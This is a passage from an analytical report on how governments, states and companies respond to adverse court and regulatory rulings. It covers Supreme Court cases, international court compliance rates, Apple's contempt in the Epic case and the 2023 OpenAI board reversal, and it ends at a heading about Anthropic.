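The administration responded differently when it lost in the Supreme Court. In February 2026 the Court ruled six to three that a law on economic emergencies does not authorise tariffs. The same day, Trump announced new tariffs under a different law.

On 29 June the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook could stay on the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. President Trump had tried to dismiss her without adequate notice or a chance to respond, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026) explains. The Court did not decide whether his accusations of mortgage fraud were true, so he could try again. Trump said he had lost on "a strictly procedural basis" and promised to "take appropriate action immediately", according to Fox Business' *Supreme Court rules on Trump's attempt to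 fire Fed governor Lisa Cook*.

A day later the Court struck down his order denying automatic citizenship to some children born in the United States. It held that children born there are citizens at birth even if their parents are in the country unlawfully or temporarily (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision*). Trump first called on Congress to end birthright citizenship, then signed two new orders on 6 August, which IANS's *Trump issues new orders to limit ‘birthright citizenship’* (2026) describes as narrowly focused. Five days later the American Civil Liberties Union was asking a court to stop them (Burnett 2026, *ACLU wants a judge to protect newborn children*).

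All three times, Trump looked for another legal route to a similar result and did not announce that he would ignore the Court. Taking another route can be full compliance. The tariff ruling concerned only one law, and a second attempt to dismiss Cook would respect the June decision if she got proper notice and a hearing. The citizenship orders are the hardest to classify. They repeat what the Court forbade if they deny citizenship to any child covered by its holding, but otherwise they are a new policy that needs a new ruling.

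Three cases are too few to show that this administration always obeys the Supreme Court, and in an earlier case it resisted. In 2025 the government deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia to El Salvador by mistake. The Supreme Court said that a judge could order officials to "facilitate" his return but questioned whether she could order them to "effectuate" it. Litman and Deacon describe how the government used that distinction to keep resisting, although Trump had admitted that he could get Abrego Garcia back with a phone call. Just Security lists repeated findings of noncompliance in the case, both before and after his return.

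### Which orders officials obey

These cases suggest several indicators, but nobody has measured how strong they are. Most published lists contain only violations, so they don't show whether vague orders, for example, are disobeyed more often than clear ones. Researchers could test this by also coding the roughly 220 lawsuits in which courts blocked an action and the Associated Press found no ruling of a violation.

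The clarity of a court order probably matters less than it first appears. Vague words such as "facilitate" give officials room to argue, but the instruction to turn the planes around and the order to pay Yucatán's electoral council were both clear. A precise order makes disobedience easier to prove, but this deters only officials who expect to face consequences if it is proved.

**The prospect of reversal** has better support. In December 2025 Judge Sunshine Sykes ruled against the policy of holding immigrants without bond. A senior Justice Department official said her ruling wasn't binding, and the administration kept denying detainees a chance of release. She ruled against the administration again in February, but in March an appeals court blocked that decision and said she had probably exceeded her authority by requiring hearings nationwide, so officials who had waited lost little. The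 Supreme Court had also granted 23 of the administration's emergency requests at least in part by late December 2025, and denied five.

Officials may disobey mainly when they expect to win on appeal, or winning appeals may encourage them to disobey more often, as Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in a dissent. Either way, a forecaster can check before the ruling how higher courts have treated similar orders. The prospect of winning on appeal may also explain much of the difference between levels of court, because a government that has lost in the Supreme Court cannot appeal further.

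**Who must carry out the order** also matters. Cook could stay in her job as long as the Federal Reserve kept treating her as a governor, and the White House only had to leave her alone. Abrego Garcia could not come home unless the officials who had deported him arranged it. Parrillo likewise found that compliance was most difficult when a court ordered an agency to take some positive action. Using force is also a problem for courts, because the US Marshals, who enforce their orders, belong to the executive branch.

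**Earlier conduct in the same case** is the easiest indicator to observe. In September 2026 a Trump-appointed judge again held the administration in contempt, this time for deporting an asylum-seeker to El Salvador twice in violation of three court orders, according to ABC News' *Judge finds Trump administration in contempt for twice deporting asylum-seeker* (2026). Minnesota's chief federal judge, Patrick Schiltz, counted 210 violated orders in 143 cases, so some cases had more than one. Most of the habeas cases still ended in compliance, so a first violation should lower the forecast probability of prompt obedience more than that of eventual obedience.

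## Records of states that lose before international courts

International courts have no police, so their records show what losing states do when enforcement is weakest. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, relies on the Security Council to enforce its judgments. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) points out that the Council has never done so. States still carry out many of the rulings they lose, though often only in part or years late.

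### Compliance rates at four courts

Compliance with the ICJ's final judgments is high in the older figures. *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues* covers 29 rulings by the ICJ and its predecessor. States carried out 25 of them, carried out three more after an appeal, and ignored one.

Paulson (2004), in *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987*, judged compliance by whether the losing state accepted the judgment as final and made a reasonable effort to carry it out in good faith. By his count, full compliance fell from 80% of decisions between 1946 and 1987 to 60% between 1987 and 2004. Only five judgments in the later period fell short of full compliance, so reclassifying one of them would change that period's rate by about eight percentage points.

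In *Patience and Perseverance*, Webb (2024) reviewed the final judgments of the past decade. Of the 13 she classes as requiring action, states complied fully with five, partly with four and not at all with four. Some of the failures are debatable. She counts as a failure a 2023 judgment that left Iran and the United States to agree on compensation, because nobody had reported any negotiations by that October, only six months later. Japan's case looks more like evasion, because it created a new whaling programme in the same ocean after the court ended its Antarctic one in 2014.

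The ICJ can also issue interim orders, which bind the parties until the final judgment. States have disobeyed about half of these in substance since 2001, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *In the Public Eye* (2026). But whenever the court has asked a state to report on its compliance, the state has sent a report. Myanmar, which the court ordered in 2020 to prevent genocide against the Rohingya, submitted 12 reports totalling almost 1,600 pages. Its government meanwhile continued to attack the Rohingya, as Garay and colleagues describe. A promise to report is therefore weak evidence that a state will comply.

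The payment of damages is the easiest obligation to measure at the European Court of Human Rights. The Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions of the European Court* (2026) records 831 payments in 2025, 599 of them on time. These figures leave out Russia. They also leave out 691 cases in which a state had not confirmed payment more than six months after the deadline, so the true share of payments made on time is probably lower.

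The Inter-American Court of Human Rights divides its judgments into separate measures, such as paying damages, apologising in public or prosecuting the people responsible. In *The Effectiveness of the Inter-American System of Human Rights Protection*, Basch, Filippini and colleagues (2010) examined 462 measures from judgments, settlements and recommendations by the Inter-American Commission between 2001 and 2006. States had carried out 36% fully and 14% partly. They paid money much more readily than they investigated or punished anyone.

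Counting compliance by whole judgments instead of individual measures would make the same conduct look much worse. If a judgment orders eight measures and a state has an independent 80% chance of carrying out each one, it has only a 17% chance of completing all eight.

States that lose World Trade Organization (WTO) disputes have a better record, partly because the winner can get permission to retaliate with tariffs. *Compliance by WTO Members with Adverse WTO Dispute Settlement Rulings* (Wilson, 2007) covers 109 reports adopted between 1995 and March 2007, about nine in ten of which found a violation. Nearly all the losing governments said they would comply, and most had already done so. A rich loser can also pay to keep its policy. After losing to Brazil over cotton subsidies, the United States agreed in 2010 to pay $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while the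 subsidies continued.

Since December 2019, governments that lose at the first stage of a WTO dispute have had an easier way to avoid complying. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body until it had too few members to hear cases, so a losing government can now appeal a decision and keep it from ever becoming binding. These appeals don't lower the measured compliance rate, because they leave no binding ruling to disobey.

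| Court and source | Cases | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICJ, final judgments (Paulson) | 1946–1987 | Full compliance | 80% |
| ICJ, final judgments (Paulson) | 1987–2004, about a dozen | Full compliance | 60% |
| ICJ, final judgments (Webb) | 13 in the past decade that required action | Full compliance | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| ICJ, interim orders (Völkerrechtsblog) | Since 2001 | Obeyed in substance | About 50% |
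| European Court of Human Rights (Council of Europe) | 831 payments recorded in 2025 | Paid on time | 72% |
| Inter-American system (Basch and colleagues) | 462 measures, 2001–2006 | Carried out fully | 36% |
| WTO (Wilson) | 109 reports, 1995–2007 | Brought its policy into line | Most |

The table doesn't rank the courts, since paying damages on time is a much easier task than prosecuting soldiers or giving up land.

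### How long European states take

After a state loses at the European Court of Human Rights, a committee of member governments keeps the case open until it is satisfied that the state has paid any damages, helped the victim and fixed any wider problem. Cases that reveal a new wider problem are called leading cases. At the end of 2025, the Council of Europe had 1,162 leading cases open, again excluding Russia, and 526 were more than five years old. It warns that states with open cases aren't necessarily disobeying the court, because many are still working on complicated reforms.

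The committee closed 194 leading cases in 2025, compared with 1,149 open at the start of the year, so an open case had roughly a one in six chance of closing. The chance was about 21% for cases under standard supervision and 8% for those under enhanced supervision, which the committee uses for urgent or complex problems. All 27 enhanced cases it closed had been open for at least two years. A forecast of whether a state will finish a major reform within two years of losing should therefore start from a low probability, even if the state is cooperating.

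The committee's practice for closing cases also affects these figures. Closures rose from 1,805 in 2016 to 3,437 in 2017, mainly because the committee began to close repeat cases once the individual victims had their remedy, even if the underlying problem remained.

The average age of closed cases would understate the delay because it leaves out cases that are still open. Researchers instead estimate the chance that an open case will close in the next period. *Are New Democracies Better Human Rights Compliers?* (Grewal and Voeten, 2015) applies this method to more than 1,000 leading cases. The study matches cases from new democracies with similar ones from established democracies, because new democracies tend to receive harder judgments. It also controls for the capacity of each country's bureaucracy and courts.

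New democracies at first carried out judgments faster than established democracies carried out similar ones, but the advantage shifted toward established democracies the longer a judgment stayed open. Grewal and Voeten suggest that new democracies have good reason to prove themselves quickly, but may lack the checks and balances that eventually push a reluctant executive to act. A new democracy's chance of complying can therefore be high in the first year after a judgment and low by the sixth.

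Hillebrecht (2014), in *Domestic Politics and International Human Rights Tribunals*, also explains compliance by politics inside the state. She argues that it needs a coalition of executives, legislators and judges, who may want to advertise their respect for human rights or to use a ruling as cover for reforms they already favoured. Some governments also comply grudgingly, because domestic institutions leave them little choice. They often choose the easier parts of a judgment to carry out, which is consistent with the Inter-American figures.

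A judgment that needs new legislation gives more people a chance to block it, and the title of Stiansen's *Delayed but not Derailed* indicates that the result is mainly delay. In *Directing Compliance* (2019; journal version 2021), Stiansen studies whether the court can speed up compliance by naming the remedy it wants. A specific instruction makes delay easier to see and gives the ruling's domestic supporters a better argument. However, if judges give such instructions mainly in their hardest cases, a simple comparison of cases with and without them could make the instructions look harmful.

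### Unwilling or unable

A state may fail to carry out a judgment because it refuses to or because it can't. The difference matters for forecasting because money and technical help can fix a lack of capacity but won't persuade a government that has decided to refuse.

Russia and Ukraine both have large backlogs. Russia had 3,025 open cases at the end of 2025, almost 44% of the total, and owed more than €3 billion in damages and interest. It stopped communicating with the Council of Europe in March 2022 and passed laws to obstruct the execution of judgments. Ukraine had 904 open cases. The war has made it harder for Ukraine to find applicants, pay them and carry out reforms, but it kept submitting plans, and the committee closed 97 of its cases in 2025.

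Easy tasks are a good test of a state's willingness to comply. Türkiye needs no extra money or expertise to release Osman Kavala, a philanthropist whose detention the European Court condemned in 2019, yet it had not freed him by the end of 2025. Azerbaijan made one payment on time in 2025, compared with 25 the year before, while its cases awaiting confirmation of payment rose from 97 to 169. A lack of administrative capacity does not easily explain such a sudden change. A late payment alone is weaker evidence of unwillingness, as Ukraine had 419 cases awaiting confirmation.

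Sometimes one part of a state wants to comply but can't make another part do so. In 2004 the ICJ told the United States to review the convictions of Mexican nationals on death row who had been denied their right to consular help. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to carry out the judgment, but the US Supreme Court held that the judgment didn't bind American courts, and Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín. In Italy, parliament passed a law to carry out a 2012 ICJ judgment that protected Germany from lawsuits over Nazi crimes. The Constitutional Court then ruled that the judgment conflicted with the right to a remedy, as Webb recounts. A forecast based only on what the president or prime minister wanted would have been wrong in both cases.

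### Courts that avoid defiance

Judges know that governments may defy them. *The European Court of Justice, National Governments, and Legal Integration in the European Union* (Garrett, Kelemen and Schulz, 1998) models how the risk of defiance affects the European Union's highest court. The court wants to apply the law consistently because its authority depends on looking impartial, but open defiance would also damage that authority. Governments benefit from a common legal order but dislike rulings that hurt them at home.

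The model links three conditions to the behaviour of both sides:

- **Clear precedent** makes the court more likely to rule against a government, since a favourable ruling would look like surrender. It also makes defiance harder for the government to justify.
- **High domestic cost** makes the government more likely to disobey, which gives the court a reason to avoid or soften an adverse ruling if the law leaves room.
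- **A large number of affected governments** makes it more likely that they will act together to change the law or the treaty, instead of one of them disobeying alone.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the first two conditions interact. Suppose a ruling against the government is worth 10 to the court if the government obeys it and −20 if the government defies it, and each is equally likely. The ruling's expected value is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5. If the law is unclear, the court would lose only 2 in credibility by siding with the government, so it does. If precedent is clear, it would lose 15, so it rules against the government despite the risk of defiance.

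If a court sides with governments when the law is unclear and compliance would be burdensome, it will have a higher compliance rate than a court that ignores the risk of defiance, even if the governments are no more law-abiding. This is the same selection problem as with the cautious regulator, except that here judges do the selecting.

Governments can also respond to a loss collectively, as they did in a dispute over pensions. In 1990 the European Court of Justice ruled in the Barber case that occupational pensions must treat men and women equally. If the ruling applied far enough back, it could have cost employers and governments enormous sums. The governments set out a narrow reading of it in a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty, and the court later adopted that reading. A compliance study would find little defiance in this case, although the governments had largely changed the result by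 lawful means.

The ICJ may have protected its record in a similar way. In 1986 it ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua, and the United States refused to comply. Compliance improved afterwards, and one explanation Webb reports is that the court became more cautious about which cases it had the power to hear. States can also select cases. *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty* (2018) cites the legal scholar Yuval Shany's objection that they may bring only disputes that are easy to resolve.

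This also complicates the apparent decline in compliance at the ICJ. Garay and colleagues infer that it is getting worse, but they note that states now bring harder cases. A country can sue over genocide even if it is not a victim, as The Gambia did against Myanmar and South Africa did against Israel. In the year to July 2024 the court issued eight interim orders, compared with ten in its first 50 years. An order to stop an invasion is much harder to obey than most earlier orders, so the compliance rate could fall without any state becoming more defiant.

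### China and the South China Sea

The South China Sea arbitration shows that a powerful state can reject a ruling outright and still adjust some of its conduct. The Philippines started the case in 2013, after China had taken control of Scarborough Shoal, about 200 km from the Philippine coast. Both countries had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets one party begin arbitration in many disputes without the other's agreement. China took no part, arguing that the tribunal had no power to hear the case.

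In July 2016 an arbitral tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. It also found that China had violated the Philippines' rights, including by stopping Filipinos from fishing at Scarborough Shoal and building an artificial island on Mischief Reef. It did not decide who owned the shoal. China's foreign ministry called the award "null and void", and China has never withdrawn that position.

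China's conduct varied more than its statements. The new Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, sought better relations with China and said the award would "take the back seat" in talks. In late 2016 Filipino boats began fishing around the shoal again, but China kept control of the shoal and of its island on Mischief Reef. In 2019 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a research programme in Washington, judged that China was complying with two of 11 parts of the award.

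China could easily withdraw even this limited access. In 2023 the Philippine coastguard found and cut a 300-metre floating barrier near the shoal, according to Webb. In September 2025 China announced a nature reserve there. The earlier access looks more like a favour to a friendly president than acceptance of a legal duty, so a forecaster in 2017 should not have expected it to last if relations worsened.

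The base rate would also have misled a forecaster in 2016. Webb counts 15 final judgments under the convention, and states appear to have complied with all of them except the one against China. Most concerned narrower matters, such as a single sea boundary or the release of a ship. China's refusal to take part was a better but imperfect guide. Russia also refused to take part when the Netherlands sued it for seizing a Greenpeace ship, the Arctic Sunrise, but the two countries announced a settlement in 2019, two years after the tribunal ordered Russia to pay €5.4 million.

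### Nigeria and the Bakassi peninsula

In 2002 the ICJ awarded the disputed Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon and ordered Nigeria to withdraw its administration, soldiers and police "expeditiously and without condition". Nigeria at first refused to comply.

The office of the UN Secretary-General then mediated between the two presidents and set up a joint commission. Its tasks included marking the border, arranging withdrawals and dealing with the people affected. In June 2006 the two countries signed an agreement, and Nigeria withdrew its forces. Nigeria complied in substance, but late, so whether a forecast of compliance was right depended on its deadline, as in the American habeas cases.

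Several things made withdrawal easier for Nigeria than for China. Nigeria had argued its case before the court and won the maritime part of the judgment and much of the land boundary. The commission let it withdraw under an agreement with Cameroon rather than surrender publicly. China gained nothing comparable from the award and could veto any Security Council action. Two cases aren't enough to tell which difference mattered most, but they show that an angry first statement is weak evidence of what a state will do years later.

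### Which indicators carry most weight

Webb reports that earlier studies found little or no link between the legal basis of a state's consent to the court and its compliance. A state may have consented decades earlier through a treaty, under another government. Paulson found that states willing to appear before the court were more likely to comply, and appearance is more recent than consent and easy to observe. But appearing may not cause compliance, because states that already intend to disobey have less reason to appear.

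The type of remedy mainly helps forecast when a state will comply. States can pay damages quickly, but a change of law has to pass through a legislature, and the people who would have to prosecute the state's own agents often resist. States eventually carried out 28 of the 29 rulings on land, rivers and sea borders, even though losing territory is a serious loss. Many of those states wanted the dispute settled, and a border ruling can benefit both sides by ending the uncertainty. How much a particular state stands to lose therefore matters more than the type of remedy. China could easily have paid €5 million, but giving up Mischief Reef would have meant losing a military base.

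Domestic allies matter most when the government itself is reluctant to comply. Stiansen (2023) listed three safeguards in a talk at the European Court, *Compliance by Member States with Specific Indications given by the European Court*: institutions that hold the government to account, support for the court and the rule of law, and the public's ability to notice delay. A vague judgment makes delay harder for the public to notice. After the ICJ told Colombia in 2022 to stop interfering with Nicaraguan vessels in Nicaragua's waters, a Colombian representative said the judges "never ordered us to leave".

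## Records of companies that lose to courts and regulators

Companies seldom refuse an order openly, because a court can freeze their bank accounts and detain their managers. In 2024 Elon Musk's social media platform X openly refused orders from Brazil's Supreme Court to block accounts, and it closed its Brazilian office after a judge threatened to arrest its legal representative. On 30 August the court cut off access to X across the country. Within six weeks X had blocked the accounts, paid its fines and returned.

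### What companies do instead of refusing

Most companies have better options than defying a ruling. They can appeal, and if a court suspends the order during the appeal, the delay is lawful. Apple gained more than two years this way in its dispute with the games company Epic.

A company can also pay penalties instead of complying, or obey the words of an order while defeating its purpose. In 2021 the Dutch competition regulator told Apple to let dating apps use other payment systems. Apple ran up the maximum €50 million in weekly penalties before the regulator accepted its changes in June 2022. It also charged the apps a 27% commission on payments made through those other systems.

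In 2020 a California judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees. The companies appealed and warned that they might suspend service in the state, and an appeals court put the order on hold. That November voters approved a ballot measure exempting the companies, after Uber, Lyft and similar firms had spent about $200 million on the campaign. Someone who correctly forecast that the two companies would not disobey the order would still have been wrong to conclude that their drivers would become employees.

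### What deters corporate offending

Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016), in *What Works?*, combined 80 effect sizes from 58 studies of corporate crime. Effect sizes put results from different studies on a common scale so that researchers can average them. The review sorted the studies into four groups: laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (such as inspections), and several measures used together.

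Regulatory policy was the only single measure that significantly reduced offending by companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures worked more consistently. Schell-Busey and colleagues connect this to responsive regulation, in which a regulator begins with persuasion and turns to harsher penalties if the company resists.

The review doesn't show that punishment fails. Its 80 effect sizes are split among four groups, an average of 20 each, so it could easily miss a modest effect. Regulators also tend to punish the worst offenders, who may go on offending more than other companies even if punishment restrains them.

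The evidence also varies in quality. The criminologist John Braithwaite, who developed responsive regulation, praised the review as diligent in *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) but noted limits in the studies behind most of its tests. The evaluation organisation 3ie gives the review a low confidence rating, but gives a high one to *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by some of the same researchers.

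The main limitation for a forecaster is that this research is about what reduces offending in general, not whether a company obeys an order that names it. The reviews give a forecaster reason to ask whether anyone will inspect the company after it loses, but not the probability that it will obey.

### Repeat offenders and unpaid fines

In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. That is not the rate at which companies reoffend, which also depends on how many companies had settled in earlier years. Suppose 100 companies settle this year and 15 of them have settled before. Those 15 would be 1.5% of the earlier group if it had 1,000 companies, and 15% if it had 100.

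To find the real rate of repeat offending, researchers would have to follow every company for a fixed number of years after it settles and decide what counts as a repeat. A bank that settles a tax case and later a sanctions case has offended twice, but it may have kept every promise in the first settlement. Large companies also have more employees who could break the law, and prosecutors may watch known offenders more closely.

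Collection rates for large fines are just as easy to misread. Suppose a regulator imposes €1 billion in fines. Companies have paid €300 million, €100 million is overdue, and appeals have suspended the remaining €600 million. The regulator has collected 30% of what it imposed but 75% of what is due. In the European Union, a company that challenges a fine can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying at once, so a company with an unpaid fine may still be following the rules. A company can also pay a fine and continue the conduct it was fined for, so payment doesn't prove obedience.

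None of these figures is a reliable base rate for how often companies obey orders addressed to them, but individual cases show how a company decides whether to comply.

### What the court ordered Apple to do

Epic, which makes the game Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over its App Store rules. Apple took up to 30% of what users spent on digital goods inside iPhone apps, and it banned developers from directing users to other ways to pay. After a trial in 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Epic's federal antitrust claims but found that the ban broke California's unfair competition law.

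Her injunction was 75 words long, by the count in Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the US Supreme Court to hear the case. Apple could no longer prohibit developers from including "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that led to other ways to pay, but the order did not mention commissions.

An appeals court suspended the injunction while both sides appealed. On 16 January 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and Apple told the judge the same day that it was complying. It let developers email users about other ways to pay and put links in their apps. But it charged up to 27% on anything a user bought within seven days of following a link, and it tightly controlled what the links looked like.

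A developer who sold $100 of digital goods through Apple's system kept $70. Suppose card processing on the developer's own website costs 5%. After also paying Apple's 27% commission, the developer keeps $68 from a $100 sale there. If one customer in ten gives up on the way to the website, the average falls to about $61 per $100 of attempted sales.

### What Apple's internal documents showed

In March 2024, Epic asked the judge to enforce the injunction. At hearings that May, she began to suspect that Apple was withholding the real reasons for its decision, so she ordered it to produce its documents about the decision. Apple claimed legal privilege over many of them but withdrew or lost most of those claims.

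According to the appeals court's opinion, Apple compared two plans in 2023. One had no commission but restricted the wording, appearance and position of links. The other lifted most of those restrictions but charged 27%. Apple combined the 27% commission with the first plan's restrictions, although it believed that few developers would use links for a discount of only three percentage points.

Apple had also studied how many customers would give up when a link took them out of an app, and at what point developers would lose money by using links. In the example above, a developer paying no commission on links would earn more from them unless over a quarter of customers gave up, but with the 27% commission the developer would earn less from links even if no customers gave up.

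Some of the restrictions were meant to put customers off. Apple's staff chose the phrase "external website" for a warning screen because it "sounds scary". Apple also required any permitted "button" to match the page behind it, so that users saw only text.

Apple said it had based the commission on a report by outside consultants. But it appears to have chosen the rate in July 2023, and the report is dated January 2024. The judge called its reliance on the report a sham. She also found that Phil Schiller, who ran the App Store, had argued for complying, but that the chief executive, Tim Cook, had sided with the finance team.

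On 30 April 2025 she held Apple in contempt. MLex's *Apple found to be in contempt of US injunction* (2025) quotes her finding that Apple had acted "solely to maintain its revenue stream". A&O Shearman's *Northern District Of California Finds Willful Violation Of Injunction By Apple* (2025) notes that she also found that a senior executive had given false testimony. She referred Apple and the executive to prosecutors. Her new order was far more detailed and banned any commission on purchases outside an app. Apple changed its American rules within days, while appealing.

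### The appeals, and how to score the case

In December 2025 the appeals court upheld the contempt finding. It read "prohibit" to include "severely hinder", so the word covered Apple's commission. But it held that a permanent ban on all commissions went too far as a sanction for civil contempt. A judge said at the hearing that the ban was worth "billions of dollars", according to Courthouse News. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Apple may now charge only for costs that are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to coordinate the link. The trial judge has to set the amount.

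On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether a court can hold a company in contempt for violating only the "spirit" of an injunction, according to the docket for *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). In August Justice Elena Kagan refused to pause the proceedings in the trial court. The Court will hear the argument on 11 January 2027.

Apple argues that it could not know the injunction covered commissions, and the appeals court accepted that the text does not address them. Apple also cites an offshore drilling dispute in which a judge blocked a government moratorium, officials introduced a new one with the same scope, and a different appeals court held that this was not contempt. Epic replies that Apple's standard would force courts to forbid each new evasion separately, creating "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole", as Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'* reports.

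The Supreme Court's answer could change how forecasters score the same conduct. If Apple wins, its commission may no longer count as a violation, and companies will be able to comply more narrowly without risking contempt. Recorded compliance could then rise even if companies behave worse. But Apple would still have broken the injunction in other ways, because the appeals court found that the company's limits on buttons and link wording violated even the literal text.

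The judge found Apple in contempt more than 15 months after the injunction took effect. Epic claims that the contempt delayed competition by more than two years and earned Apple billions in fees, according to Gadget Hacks. Epic has an interest in a large figure, but Apple had a clear incentive not to comply even if the true sum is much smaller. Apple kept most developers on its own payment system throughout those months, and the main remedies applied only to its conduct after the contempt finding.

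### Which signs were visible beforehand

The best evidence available before January 2024 was Apple's response to a similar order in the Netherlands, where it allowed other payment systems and charged the same 27%. A forecaster who knew this could have predicted the American commission almost exactly.

The wording of the injunction was another sign. It specified what Apple could not prohibit but did not mention price, which determined whether a link was worth using. The 2021 judgment had also said that Apple could still charge developers a commission if they stopped using its payment system for in-app purchases. Apple could therefore expect to have a legal argument, though the courts later decided that it had misread the passage.

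Apple also wrote the rules that the injunction was meant to change. Developers could use links only on terms that Apple set, so Apple could carry out its plan without anyone else's cooperation.

Outsiders could not see the most damaging evidence (the two plans, the discussion of the warning screen and Schiller's advice) until the judge forced Apple to produce the documents. Apple's public promise to comply was almost useless as an indicator, because a company would have made it whether it planned to comply fully or narrowly.

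These signs are easier to see now that the result is known. Measuring their strength would also require cases of companies that obeyed similar orders.

### How a protecting government changes a company's position

In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. After a two-year investigation, the Commission found, among other things, that X's blue checkmarks were deceptive and could expose users to scams (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

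X and Musk asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Theirs is the first challenge to a penalty under this law to reach that court. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join the cases on their side. It argues that the Commission has no jurisdiction over American companies that are not present in the EU. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the government also objects that the Commission looked past X's corporate structure to Musk himself and his unrelated companies.

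A lawsuit in the General Court does not suspend the Commission's decision, so X's compliance depends on what it does about the checkmarks and the fine while the case is pending. The American application doesn't change X's obligations under the decision, but it may change what X expects to happen if it ignores them.

A government friendly to the company can lower s, the chance of punishment in the expected-penalty formula, by frightening the regulator. If s falls from 60% to 30%, a €120 million penalty deters the company only when it would gain less than €36 million by continuing, instead of less than €72 million.

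A Commission spokesman told reporters that it was ready to defend the fine in court and that "nothing will change because of a DSA case", including in talks about American tariffs. A wavering regulator would probably say the same, so the Commission's next decisions against American platforms will be better evidence of whether it has been deterred. If it becomes more cautious about whom it fines, companies could comply more often simply because it avoids fining those likely to resist.

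X had reason to expect American help before the application. US officials had already criticised the Digital Services Act as censorship, and in July 2026 the Justice Department had moved to intervene in a lawsuit over gas turbines at a data centre run by Musk's AI company, xAI. X's retreat in Brazil came before the current US administration took office, so X may give way less readily now.

A government can also help a company without shielding it from enforcement. In the Apple case, the US government formally supports neither side. But it agrees with Apple in its brief that violating the spirit of an injunction is not enough for contempt, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's arguments* (2026). That could help Apple win, but it would not protect Apple from enforcement if Apple lost and disobeyed the ruling.

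### Indicators for companies

| Indicator | Evidence from these cases | Compliance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The gain from continuing exceeds the likely penalty | Apple protected a large revenue stream, and the main remedies applied only afterwards | Less likely |
| Executives face personal liability | Apple changed its rules within days of an order that also referred an executive to prosecutors | More likely |
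| One person controls the company | Musk controls X, and Cook overrode Schiller at Apple | Depends on that person |
| The company needs the market concerned | X gave way in Brazil after losing access to its users | More likely |
| Outsiders can easily check compliance | Anyone could see Apple's links, but proving its motives took a year of litigation | More likely |
| A powerful government protects the company | The US government has applied to support X against the Commission | Less likely |

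Apple's case is limited evidence that the threat of personal liability makes companies comply. Its new order was also much more specific than the old one, and either the threat or the specificity could explain why it obeyed so quickly. The executive was also threatened over testimony about the plan, not for designing it. An executive who expects prosecutors to act only against perjury has a reason to be truthful in court, but not necessarily to comply with the order.

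Who controls the company can raise or lower the forecast chance that it will comply. If one owner decides, his past statements and behaviour are a better guide than the company's compliance department. In a company with many decision-makers, it matters whether the people who favour obeying can block a plan or, like Schiller, can only advise against it.

Dependence can also favour the company. X needed its Brazilian users more than Brazil needed X, but Californians relied on Uber and Lyft for transport, so the companies gained leverage by threatening to suspend service. A forecaster should compare what the company and the public would each lose if the company left, and how soon each would feel the loss.

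## Case reports on AI developers

Few AI developers have yet received a binding order that threatened their core business, so the evidence on how they would respond comes from a small set of cases. In several of these, the decision came from inside the company.

### How OpenAI's board reversed itself

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The vote was valid. A nonprofit controlled the company, its directors chose their own successors, and no investor could vote them out. Four of the six directors supported the removal, and the other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

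Within five days of removing Altman, the directors agreed to take him back, because they could not run the company without people who opposed his removal. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to remove him. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, made the threat credible by offering jobs to Altman and Brockman and, according to the letter, to any employee who wanted to follow them. Investors also pressed for Altman's return, and the dispute endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had voted against Altman then left the board.

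Nobody disobeyed the board's vote to remove Altman as chief executive. He lost the post, and the same board later reversed its decision. Many people therefore regard the pressure on the board as legitimate. Employees are free to resign, investors to withhold money, and a partner to hire whom it likes. The directors had also given staff almost no specific reasons for the removal. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

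The opposing argument is that OpenAI's nonprofit structure was meant to let directors put the mission ahead of investors, but people with money at stake defeated them the first time they used that power against the chief executive. Two of the departed directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, argued in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

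Whichever view is right, a forecaster needed to ask separately whether Altman would obey the vote, which he did, and whether the vote would still stand a month later, which it did not. The case also complicates one of the theoretical indicators. Dragu and Polborn's reasoning implies that a loser who needs many people's help will find it harder to defy an outcome. At OpenAI, the winners needed the staff's help, but the staff sided with the loser. Dependence on employees therefore favours compliance only if the employees support the procedure, or at least its result.

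### Who could overturn a vote at Anthropic

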